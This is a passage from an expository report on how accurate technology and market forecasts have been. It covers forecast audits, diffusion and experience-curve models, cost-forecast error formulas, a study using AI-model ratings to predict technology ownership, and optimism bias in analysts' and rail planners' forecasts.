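Information technologies again did better than physical ones. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 times if statements that were exactly half true count as correct, and about once in 29 times if they count as wrong.

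These audits can score only the forecasts that people made. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone predicting them, and they call this perhaps their most serious limitation. Such an audit would not count wireless earphones, which the 2016 forecast for wearable electronics largely missed. Audits therefore detect overly optimistic forecasts more reliably than missed opportunities.

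### Forecasts with dates

In 2011, the company that later carried out the Mullins audit analysed 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, reports the results. A forecast counted as correct if its date was early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were correct, compared with 14 percent of those with longer horizons.

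Long-range forecasts missed more often even though the window for counting a forecast as correct widened with the horizon.

Mullins used the same rule five years later and found no such drop. Her forecasts came from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s, and all had horizons of at least ten years. After she removed 12 forecasts with extreme errors, 423 remained. The raw hit rates were almost the same at every horizon, but the tolerance gave longer forecasts wider windows, which made them more likely to succeed by luck. Mullins calculated how often a random date would pass, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast, with a window of seven years, would succeed by luck 7 times in 59, and a thirty-year forecast, with a window of 19 years, would succeed 19 times in 59. The last column of this table averages her figures over each range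 of horizons.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Hit rate | Hit rate of random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 31% |

The ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as random dates would have, while the forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded only 1.2 times as often. So although the hit rates were equal, the longer-range forecasts showed much less skill, which fits the usual belief that distant forecasts are worse.

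The comparison with random dates is crude because it assumes that every event happens within the 59 years. Many never happened, so someone guessing at random would do worse than the table suggests. Correcting for this would lower all three figures in the last column but probably leave them in the same order.

Mullins compared each forecasting method with a single success rate of 21 percent for random guesses. That rate averages over horizons from 1 to 36 years, but all her forecasts were for at least ten years ahead. Leaving out the shorter horizons raises it to 25 percent. She concluded that every method beat guessing, but her test could not support this for all of them. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and tested whether the data contradicted that. Expert forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time in this comparison, below the rate for guesses. The shortfall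 was small enough to be chance, so the test did not reject her assumption, but that is no evidence that the experts did better than guessing. Trend analysis, computer models and scenarios did beat her 21 percent rate by more than chance would explain.

The two audits' results still differ for forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead. Mullins found that 34 percent of these succeeded, while Fye and colleagues found 14 percent for all forecasts more than ten years ahead. The ranges are nearly the same because, according to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers. Mullins included subjects other than technology, but that does not explain the gap, because 37 percent of the technology forecasts in her sample succeeded. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy picked Mullins' documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the forecasts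 in them may be better than the average forecast of their time.

Both audits also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to contradict Schnaars' long list of overoptimistic forecasts that failed. The results differ partly because errors measured in years leave out events that never happened. In Mullins' sample, 187 of the 423 forecasts, or 44 percent, had no date to compare. Some of these predicted that an existing state of affairs would continue, and Mullins did not look for a date if it had ended. The rest include predictions of events that never happened, the kind of failure Schnaars wrote about.

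### Methods and documents

Fye and colleagues concluded that quantitative methods are best at predicting when something will happen and experts are best at predicting whether it will. Mullins' results support the first conclusion but contradict the second. Quantitative trend analysis, which extends a measured series into the future, had a hit rate of 48 percent, compared with 16 percent for expert opinion. In her trimmed sample, 52 of 78 quantitative trend forecasts came true, whether or not on time, compared with 19 of 58 expert forecasts.

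These comparisons are weaker evidence about methods than they seem, because 60 of Mullins' 61 expert forecasts come from one document, a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the research organisation RAND. The study introduced the Delphi method, which the University of Michigan later used for its robot panel, and drew on more than 100 experts in areas such as space exploration, scientific breakthroughs and weapons, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* The data cannot show whether a low score means that experts forecast badly, that Delphi works badly, that breakthroughs are hard to predict, or that these particular people did poorly in 1964.

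Some of the 1964 forecasts were also hard to interpret. The experts predicted that armies would have a light rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. They also predicted general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against individual diseases were already common. They presumably had something more advanced in mind. The predicted events that did occur came on average six years before the predicted date, which makes the experts look too cautious, but some of that gap may have arisen because the scorers counted simpler technologies than the experts meant.

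The same problem affected other documents. Mullins removed 12 forecasts because their errors exceeded 23 years. Five of those predicted something that, according to the scorers, had already happened. One from 1975 expected a robotic technology in 1995, but the scorers dated its arrival to 1961. If the forecasters meant a more capable robot than the one the scorers found, the forecast could have been too early rather than 34 years too late.

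The lead of quantitative trend analysis also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes in 28 forecasts, or 68 percent. Without it, the method's hit rate falls from 48 to 37 percent, about the same as for computer models. *Outlook for Space* also had the highest share of verified forecasts that required moderate interpretation, at 79 percent. Other trend forecasts did worse. A UN study of urban and rural populations scored 43 percent, and agricultural forecasts by the UN's food organisation scored 20 percent, though there were only ten.

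The subject of a forecast may explain some of the remaining difference in accuracy. A growing population will usually reach the predicted figure in some year, so a trend forecast of population has a good chance of coming true eventually. A predicted scientific breakthrough may never occur. To compare methods fairly, an auditor would need experts and trend analysts to forecast the same things at the same time.

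Mullins found that the subject mattered. Economic forecasts had the lowest hit rate, at 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology and 41 percent for population. Most of the economic forecasts were about measures such as growth in national output. One predicted that the world economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year during the 1990s. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general, so their low hit rate may partly reflect the method rather than the subject. Still, forecasting revenue is more like forecasting national output than forecasting a new kind of laser, so the economic hit rate is the more worrying comparison.

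She then looked for combinations of features, such as method, subject and horizon, that predicted a forecast's accuracy, and found none. But she counted a combination only if it explained about 80 percent of the variation in the errors, so weaker relationships may exist.

A larger uncertainty is that she could not verify 43 percent of the assessable forecasts, because she lacked time or good enough information. Of the rest, 152, or 35 percent, succeeded. The overall success rate would be 20 percent if all the unverified forecasts had failed and 63 percent if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts without good statistics probably differ from those with them, and market forecasts for new products usually lack them.

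### Existing and selling

The audits measured different things, so their hit rates are easier to understand next to the rules that produced them.

| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A qualified system, a product on sale or an experimental use | 76% (average score) |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | An average rating of "good prediction" or better | about 45% |
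| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | The event happened within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Schnaars | Predicted growth markets | The market materialised | 20–25% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead | The event happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |

In the first four rows, the hit rate falls as the test gets harder, from a working system somewhere in the world to a market of paying customers. Fye and colleagues' result shows that meeting a deadline can be as hard as finding a market. The differences could also come from the forecasts themselves, because each audit used its own sample. Wise avoided that problem by comparing two kinds of prediction within one study. He found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

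There is also a logical reason to expect this. A product has to exist before anyone can buy it, so the chance that a market reaches a given size can never exceed the chance that the product exists:

Chance of reaching the forecast sales = chance that the product exists × chance of those sales if it exists

Schnaars's result and Kott and Perconti's could both be right. If 76 percent of predicted technologies come to exist, as in the military audit, and a third of those sell as well as forecast, then 25 percent of the sales forecasts succeed, which is about what Schnaars found. The one-third figure is an assumption.

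Many market forecasts are about technologies that already exist, so the first factor hardly matters. American factories already had robots in 1981, utilities already ran reactors in 1975, and 3D printers were on sale in 2014. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast that any of these would exist would have scored 1. Yet forecasters overestimated unit sales of all three by factors of 2 to 10. A high hit rate in predicting which technologies will exist is therefore no reason to trust a sales forecast for a machine that engineers have already demonstrated.

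Schnaars, Albright and Mullins all drew on *The Year 2000*, so their agreement that most forecasts fail is less independent than it appears. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the book, on population and the labour force as well as technology, and found that 12 of them, or 38 percent, had succeeded. This is close to Albright's 45 percent for the list of innovations, even though one audit used dates and the other a panel of judges. The book is from the most optimistic period that Schnaars studied, and a sample with more forecasts from the cautious 1970s or 1980s might have given a different result.

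Very little of this evidence is about market size in money. Kott and Perconti scored forecasts of weapons and sensors, Albright scored a list of innovations that included no sales figures, and Fye and colleagues scored forecasts of technological events. Mullins included economic forecasts, but mostly for whole economies. Only Schnaars studied market forecasts specifically, and a success rate does not show whether a typical failed forecast was too high by half or by a factor of ten.

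*New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* reports a survey that asked firms how accurate their sales forecasts for their own new products had been one year after launch. Accuracy averaged 58 percent overall, 72 percent for cheaper versions of existing products and 40 percent for products that were new to the world. These figures are self-reported and are averages of accuracy rather than hit rates, so they do not belong in the table above. But they suggest that novelty makes sales harder to predict even when the product is finished, the price is known and the horizon is a single year.

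The tolerance in years is also far too wide for a forecast in money. Suppose someone forecasts a market's size 25 years ahead, and the market grows by 20 percent a year. Under the 30 percent rule, the forecast succeeds if the market reaches the predicted size up to seven and a half years late. In those years the market grows by a factor of 1.2^7.5, or about 3.9, so the audit would count a forecast as a success even if it was almost four times the market's actual size in the target year.

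## Backtests of forecasting methods

A backtest allows a fair comparison of forecasting methods, which was not possible with the audits. The tester picks a past year, applies several methods to the data available at the time, and compares their forecasts of the same quantity with what followed. But the tester knows the outcome and can unintentionally favour a method that suits it.

### Air travel in the 1960s

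*A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (Armstrong and Grohman, 1972) tested three methods on one market, US domestic air travel, measured by the miles paying passengers flew each year from 1963 to 1968.

The expert judgement came from published forecasts by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose staff studied past trends and adjusted them for the changes they expected in national output, population and fares. The extrapolation assumed that air travel would keep growing at its average rate over the previous ten years. The third method was an econometric model, an equation that linked air travel per person to fares, flight speed, income and safety. It first needed forecasts of those causes, which assumed no change in safety and extended the others at their own ten-year growth rates.

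Armstrong and Grohman started from 1962 and forecast the next six years, then started from 1963 and forecast the next five, and so on. This gave 21 forecasts for each method.

| Method | Average error | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Econometric model | 5.8% | Mostly too low |
| Extrapolation | 19.3% | Always too low |
| FAA judgement | 28.1% | Always too low |

The FAA's experts forecast less accurately than a rule that used only two past figures. The econometric model was more accurate than both, and its lead in percentage points grew with each year added to the horizon. But the longest horizon was six years, since Armstrong and Grohman called anything beyond one year long-range.

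Armstrong and Grohman thought air travel had grown faster than forecast because fares fell and incomes rose so quickly. But the econometric model did not use the actual later figures for either, since its fares and incomes were projected with the same ten-year rule as the extrapolation. Its advantage must therefore have come from the relationships in the equation. Armstrong and Grohman chose some of these partly by judgement, after the 1960s boom, and acknowledged that their forecasts were not made in advance in the strictest sense.

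Better evidence comes from forecasts that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, made with its own econometric model in 1959, before the boom. Armstrong and Grohman compared them with an extrapolation from the same year. The Board's model was again more accurate, and its advantage again grew with the forecast horizon. Both tests cover only one market in one decade, and the 21 forecasts overlap so heavily that they are much closer to one independent observation than to 21.

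Armstrong's later review, *Research on Forecasting* (1986), found the same weakness in expert judgement more widely. Experts were useful for estimating current conditions but less accurate than formal methods when large changes lay ahead, and expertise beyond a minimal level added little. One reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Armstrong asked 20 business students how thick a sheet of paper would be after 40 folds. Thirteen answered less than a foot, and nobody answered more than 2,000 miles. A sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick would become about 110,000 kilometres (68,000 miles) thick.

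This could explain the FAA's low forecasts, and perhaps the low outlooks for solar power. It cannot be a general rule, because the experts who forecast robot sales in the 1980s expected far too much growth. Robots had hardly any customers then, while the FAA's staff were forecasting an industry that had grown for decades.

Air travel has since become easier to forecast. The FAA (2026) reports that its passenger-mile forecasts were off by an average of 0.9 percent for the year in progress and 9.5 percent for the fifth forecast year. These figures cover 2010 to 2019 and 2023 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years. When a model forecasts a market from its causes, errors in forecasting those causes carry over to the market forecast. The agency attributes much of its air travel error to its forecasts of national output, which were off by 7.5 percent for the fifth year.

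### Early sales and the size of the market

Armstrong and Grohman had data on air travel back to 1938. A new product has no such record, so forecasters often use a diffusion model, which needs only the sales so far. The best known is the one that Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that followed. In its basic form, the model gives the rate of sales at any moment as

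Sales per year = (M − S) × (p + q × S ÷ M)

M is the ceiling, the number of people who will ever buy the product. S is the number who have already bought it. The first bracket is therefore the number of buyers still to come, and the second is the rate at which they buy. The innovation parameter, p, is the rate at which people buy without regard to what others have done. The imitation parameter, q, measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. Sales start slowly, speed up as the number of owners grows, and decline as the market runs out of new buyers. Solving the equation gives the share of eventual buyers who have bought after t years:

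S ÷ M = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

In the basic Bass model, sales peak ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) years after launch, where p measures people's tendency to buy independently and q measures the influence of earlier buyers. The model counts only first purchases, so a forecaster has to add replacements separately.

Suppose two analysts fit this curve to the first five years of a product's sales. One estimates a ceiling of 2 million buyers, with p = 0.0025 and q = 0.41, while the other estimates 20 million, with p = 0.00025 and q = 0.40.

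| Year | Sales if the ceiling is 2 million | Sales if the ceiling is 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13,700 |
| 4 | 20,500 | 20,300 |
| 5 | 30,200 | 30,300 |
| 10 | 149,000 | 213,000 |
| 15 | 172,000 | 1,140,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 1,910,000 |

The curves for the smaller and larger markets differ by no more than about 1 percent during the first five years, but by a factor of 6.6 in year 15 and 48 in year 20. The smaller market peaks after about 12 years and the larger after about 18.

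While S is tiny compared with M, the equation gives sales of almost exactly pM + qS. The early figures can therefore be used to estimate q and pM, which is 5,000 for both analysts, but not M itself. The ceiling M affects sales only as buyers run out. After five years the smaller market has used up 4 percent of its buyers, which should slow its sales by 4 percent, but a slightly higher q is enough to hide that. Real sales data are much less precise than this, and even the counts of American robot sales in 1985 differed by more than 20 percent.

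In practice, the estimates are also systematically biased. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, observed that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. They re-estimated the model for twelve innovations as more data came in. On average, each 10 percent increase in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5 percent and lowered the estimated q by about 10 percent. If that pattern held throughout, the estimated ceiling would roughly double each time the number of adopters quadrupled.

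They then simulated sales that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise. Even with the right model, the standard estimation method could put the ceiling 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. The bias shrank as the data covered more years and came closer to the ceiling. In six innovations they examined, the estimates drifted more when the model was made more flexible by adding parameters. They concluded that the bias and drift were large enough to make long-term uses of such models problematic.

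A follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can also drift the opposite way, depending on whether adoption is skewed towards early or late buyers. Forecasters therefore cannot correct early estimates by raising them all by a fixed percentage.

This helps to explain why forecasts from early sales miss in both directions. Forecasts that extend early growth with no ceiling are eventually too high, as they were for American robots and 3D printers, while forecasts that use early sales to estimate the ceiling are more often too low. A forecaster can instead set the ceiling from the number of possible buyers and the share expected to buy, as Mulholland and colleagues did for superconducting equipment. The model then only spreads this assumed total over the years, so any error in the total carries directly into the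 forecast.

Diffusion models can forecast young markets badly even over short horizons. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early adoption of home solar panels, and the model missed the number of new adopters in later quarters by 47 percent on average. Growth had not yet begun to level off, so there was no S-shape to fit. A model in which each household weighed buying now against buying later missed by 16 percent. A similar model in which households ignored the future missed by 43 percent, so most of the improvement came from accounting for the option to wait. The most accurate model needs detailed data on households and on what the panels earn them, which exist only once people have started buying.

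Diffusion models do better when the final level is easier to predict. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, tested four of them on 25 technologies that were being displaced by newer ones, and whose use could not fall below zero. The Bass model was among the best of the four, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three data points did as well or better. MacRae also showed some of the data to 250 British managers with forecasting experience. When they saw the figures in a table rather than a graph, their pooled forecasts beat every diffusion model. Armstrong and Grohman's result therefore does not mean that formulas always beat people. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, note that no method is generally accepted as best, because the choice depends on the available data and experts and on what the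 user needs.

### Forecasting costs

Costs have been more predictable than sales, and researchers have tested cost forecasts on many more technologies. Two simple rules describe how the cost of a technology falls. The first is a general version of Moore's law, which takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. He predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Applied to costs, it makes them depend on time alone:

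Cost after t years = initial cost × e^(μt)

The rate μ is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. For solar panels it has been about −0.10, which means their cost has fallen roughly 10 percent a year.

Wright's law, which dates from 1936, makes cost depend on how much manufacturers have produced:

Cost = a × X^(−b)

The formula for an experience curve is cost = aX^(−b), where X is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one, and b is the speed of learning. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a b of 0.32 means that costs fall by about 20 percent per doubling.

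Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, costs fall by 10.6 percent every year, as they would under Moore's law. Production of many new technologies does grow this way, so it is hard to tell from past data which rule is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) backtested both rules and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

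Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stalls. Moore's law predicts that superconducting tape would have become cheaper each year whether or not anyone bought it, while Wright's law predicts that it would have stayed expensive until factories made large amounts of it. The actual outcome was closer to the Wright's law forecast.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested Moore's law on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, black-and-white televisions and many industrial chemicals. They took each possible starting year, calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, and extended it for up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts that they could compare with actual costs.

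They treated cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by μ plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent, so next year's change starts from wherever this year's ended. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast, measured in logarithms, is

K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the horizon in years, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, comes from shocks after the forecast. The second, τ² ÷ m, comes from error in the estimated trend. An estimate based on m changes has a squared error of K² ÷ m, and extending the trend for τ years multiplies the error by τ, and so the squared error by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so at longer horizons error in the trend adds more to the squared forecast error than future shocks do.

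For solar panels, K is about 0.15. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation), as a factor in either direction, of forecasts based on 5 and on 33 past changes.

| Horizon | τ + τ²/m with m = 5 | Typical miss | τ + τ²/m with m = 33 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.03 | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 10 | 1.6 times | 5.8 | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 30 | 2.3 times | 13 | 1.7 times |
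| 20 years | 100 | 4.5 times | 32 | 2.3 times |

A longer record hardly helps with next year's cost but halves the typical miss at 20 years.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. After they allowed for this persistence, one formula fitted the errors at all horizons up to 20 years. They also found that fast-improving technologies were less predictable. On their fitted line, a technology whose costs fall at a rate of 50 percent a year has yearly shocks about four times as large as one whose costs fall at 10 percent.

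Farmer and Lafond's method gives a range instead of a single figure. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Using 33 years of data, they estimated a median price for 2030 of about 15 cents, with a range of about 2 cents to 1.18 dollars at two standard deviations either way. They saw a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By this standard, many expert forecasts were too confident. Farmer and Lafond thought individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with their own, although the two did not measure quite the same thing. They also cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

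The choice of technologies makes the method look more reliable than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This is reasonable for studying how predictable progress is among technologies that improve, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would improve, and a fifth of the 66 did not clearly do so. The 66 also included only technologies with a recorded cost series, so products that failed early are probably missing. About three quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals and metals, and only three were consumer goods. Even in this sample, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted at the longest horizons, although Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

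Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied probabilistic cost forecasts of this kind to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Researchers had backtested the underlying methods on more than 50 technologies. Way and colleagues calculated the cost of the world's energy system under three scenarios and found that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels, even without counting damage from climate change. The University of Oxford's *Decarbonising the energy system by 2050 could save trillions* (2022) puts the saving at 12 trillion dollars or more. A commentary in the same journal issue, *Crystal ball to foresee energy technology progress?* (2022), called the result good news for climate policy and said it reopened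 the discussion about using probabilistic methods in energy models.

One objection is that much of the saving follows from the scenario itself, because Way and colleagues' cost forecasts are conditional on deployment. The rapid scenario assumes that the world builds a great many solar panels and batteries, which makes them cheap on an experience curve. The defence is that the study estimates what a transition would cost if governments and companies carried it out, so it is right to assume the deployment. The backtests also support the link between production and cost for many technologies. They cannot show whether the world will build as much as the scenario assumes, so the study does not forecast how many panels or batteries companies will sell.

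The other objection is that solar panels and batteries attracted this kind of study because their costs had already fallen for decades. The range around each forecast allows for a slowdown, but it is based on technologies that mostly kept improving. If some technologies permanently stop getting cheaper, the chance of a disappointing result is higher than the range implies.

### From cost to revenue

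Even with a perfect cost forecast, a revenue forecast can be far off if it misjudges the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a product's price falls with its cost by 10 percent a year for 20 years, ending up 88 percent lower. If the elasticity is 0.5 throughout, unit sales grow 2.9-fold and revenue falls by 65 percent. If it is 1.5, unit sales grow almost 24-fold and revenue nearly triples. The two revenue forecasts differ by a factor of 8.2.

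Elasticity is hard to estimate for a new product because it changes as the price falls, and early sales happen only at high prices. A price cut from $100,000 to $50,000 may bring in a few more laboratories, while a cut from $2,000 to $1,000 may bring in millions of households. The Bass model's ceiling, the number of people who will ever buy, poses the same problem because it can also rise as the price falls.

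A cost forecast is more useful when a product competes directly with something that does the same job. Farmer and Lafond consider a case where solar panels start out three times as expensive as a rival technology whose cost stays level on average. If solar costs fall by 10 percent a year, the two costs should cross after about 11 years. Their error formula gives solar about a 78 percent chance of being cheaper after 20 years if the rival's cost never changes. Electricity buyers care mainly about price, so a forecaster can use the crossing date to estimate roughly when sales might start to grow quickly. The crossing point is much harder to define for a picture telephone or a household robot, because buyers must also decide whether the product does the job.

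### Products without a sales history

Forecasters have almost no data for applying these methods to household humanoids. They have no ten-year growth rate to extend and no record of how sales respond to income or price. A Bass model fitted to one or two years of sales could give almost any estimate of the eventual number of buyers.

Cost methods need less history, but they still need some. Suppose a forecaster has five yearly prices for a home robot, which give four yearly changes, and wants to forecast its price 24 years ahead. The formula gives 24 + 24² ÷ 4 = 168. If the robot's price is as steady as that of solar panels, the forecast will typically be too high or too low by a factor of 7, and by more if shocks persist. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula only up to 20 years ahead. It also assumes that the product stays the same, but a robot that can cook is a different product from one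 that can only carry laundry.

A long-range cost forecast based on an experience curve depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots to 1 billion takes about 16.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the last robot costs 2.5 percent as much as the ten-thousandth. If each cuts it by 10 percent, the last robot costs 17 percent as much, which is about seven times the first estimate. A few years of production data are not enough to tell these rates apart. The forecast is also circular, because the forecaster has to assume a billion robots to calculate the price that is supposed to explain why people bought them.

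When a product has no sales history, forecasters can borrow the adoption curve of a similar product, but there is no clear rule for choosing one, and data on failed products are scarce. They can also ask people whether they would buy the product, but such surveys overestimate actual purchases. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, describe these problems and test an approach that starts from a product's perceived qualities instead.

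Vartanova and colleagues used a 2022 survey in which 678 American adults said which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned. The respondents also rated the technologies they knew on usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval. The researchers left out one technology at a time, used the other 64 to estimate how ownership related to the ratings and to a technology's age, and then predicted ownership of the one left out. They repeated the test with ratings from two AI models in place of the human ones.

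| Basis of the prediction | Average error, in percentage points of ownership |
|---|---|
| Age of the technology only | 14.4 |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

The AI ratings look much better, but they date from 2026, when people already knew which of these products had become common, and that knowledge may have influenced the ratings. Vartanova and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of the models on newer products and found no sign of this. They could not run the same check on the 65 technologies behind the main result, because even the earlier versions had information about how those had fared. The human ratings are less open to this objection, though people in 2022 also knew which products were popular. Those ratings cut the error by only 17 percent.

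The method was also much better at predicting how many people owned a product at a given time than how ownership would change. Assuming no change between 2022 and 2025 gave an average error of 3.2 percentage points. A formula using only the 2022 ownership level and the product's age reduced the error to 2.6 points, and adding the ratings made almost no difference. Ownership of most of the products barely changed in those three years, so this was a weak test of whether ratings can predict growth.

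Vartanova and colleagues then predicted 2027 ownership for eleven new products, including 1X Neo, a humanoid home robot. Their prediction for Neo is 1.04 percent with Claude's ratings and 0.44 percent with GPT's. If those shares held for all of the roughly 130 million American households, about 1.4 million or 0.6 million would own one. The predictions differ by a factor of 2.4 only a year ahead, and both come from an equation based on products that had been on the market for years. The equation leaves out price so that it can work for products that do not have one yet. Estimating revenue would therefore require a separate forecast of the robots' price and how often owners will replace them.

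## How incentives and enthusiasm shape the published numbers

Early sales rarely show how large a new market will become, so optimism and the wishes of whoever is paying can influence the figure a forecaster publishes. This influence is hard to measure in long-range market forecasts because research firms seldom compare their old figures with what happened. Better records exist for two related kinds of forecast: stock analysts' predictions of how fast companies' profits will grow, and planners' predictions of how many people will use a new railway.

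### Analysts' growth forecasts

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok compared analysts' long-term growth forecasts for American companies with the growth that followed between 1982 and 1998. Each year they sorted the companies into five groups by forecast growth and tracked their profits for five years. The last column of this table shows how far forecast profits would exceed actual profits after five years at the two median rates.

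| Group, by forecast | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Forecast ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 1.2 |
| Third | 12.3% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 1.4 |
| Highest | 22.4% | 9.5% | 1.7 |

The forecasts were too high in every group, and the error was largest where analysts expected the most. The true error in the top group was probably larger, because the actual figures cover only companies that survived, and about 38 percent of that group disappeared between the first year and the fifth. Analysts ranked the groups roughly correctly, but Chan and colleagues found that differences in dividends alone would have predicted most of the gap between the top and bottom groups, because companies that pay low dividends keep more money to invest in growth.

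Analysts and investors seemed to believe that a company that had grown fast for several years would keep doing so. If growth in one year were unrelated to growth in the next, about 3.1 percent of companies would beat the median five years in a row by luck. The actual share was 3.0 percent for profits and 6.3 percent for sales, twice what luck would produce. Market forecasts are about sales, so a forecaster has some reason to expect fast growth to last.

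Very fast growth rarely lasted long, however. Only about 10 percent of companies increased their sales by more than 18 percent a year over ten years, and only about 2 percent exceeded 27.6 percent, counting sales per share with dividends reinvested. The forecast of 31,350 American robot sales in 1990 required sales to grow by 35 percent a year for nine years. A new market can grow faster than an established company because it starts from almost nothing, and the number of American mobile phone subscribers grew by 29 percent a year in the late 1990s. Still, a forecaster who assumes such a rate for decades is predicting exceptional growth.

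Chan and colleagues suggest that analysts may have misjudged growth or may have had an interest in high forecasts, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Investors, who lose money when they are wrong, made a similar mistake. Shares in the companies that went on to grow fastest were fairly cheap beforehand and became expensive only after that growth. Investors seem to have expected past growth to continue, so at least part of the optimism probably had nothing to do with analysts' incentives.

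### Honest optimism and deliberate misstatement

Railway planners have a more obvious reason to publish a high figure, since a government is more likely to pay for a line that many people will use. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries, using the forecast that decision-makers had when they approved each project and the traffic in its first year of operation.

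| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 25 | 183 |
| Average difference between actual and forecast traffic | −51.4% | +9.5% |
| Traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Traffic more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

The average railway attracted less than half the passengers that planners had forecast, a forecast ratio of about 2.1. These figures exclude two German lines that Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated as outliers. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5 percent and the ratio to about 1.7. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but in both directions.

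Bangkok built its Skytrain for a forecast of 2.5 times as many passengers as it got, so its platforms are too long for its trains and many carriages stand idle. Rail projects also tend to go over budget, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) puts the average overrun at 44.7 percent. A line with the average error in both cost and traffic would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned.

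Flyvbjerg and colleagues distinguish two causes, which call for different remedies. One is honest optimism. Planners who concentrate on the details of their own project tend to overlook how similar projects turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and took eight years. Planners can correct this kind of mistake by starting from a reference class of past projects.

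The other cause is deliberate misstatement. A planner may know that a forecast is too high and publish it anyway to win funding. Better methods will not help if the planner does not want an accurate figure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose independent reviews, public access to the forecasts, and an end to national grants that local governments can spend only on one kind of project, such as rail.

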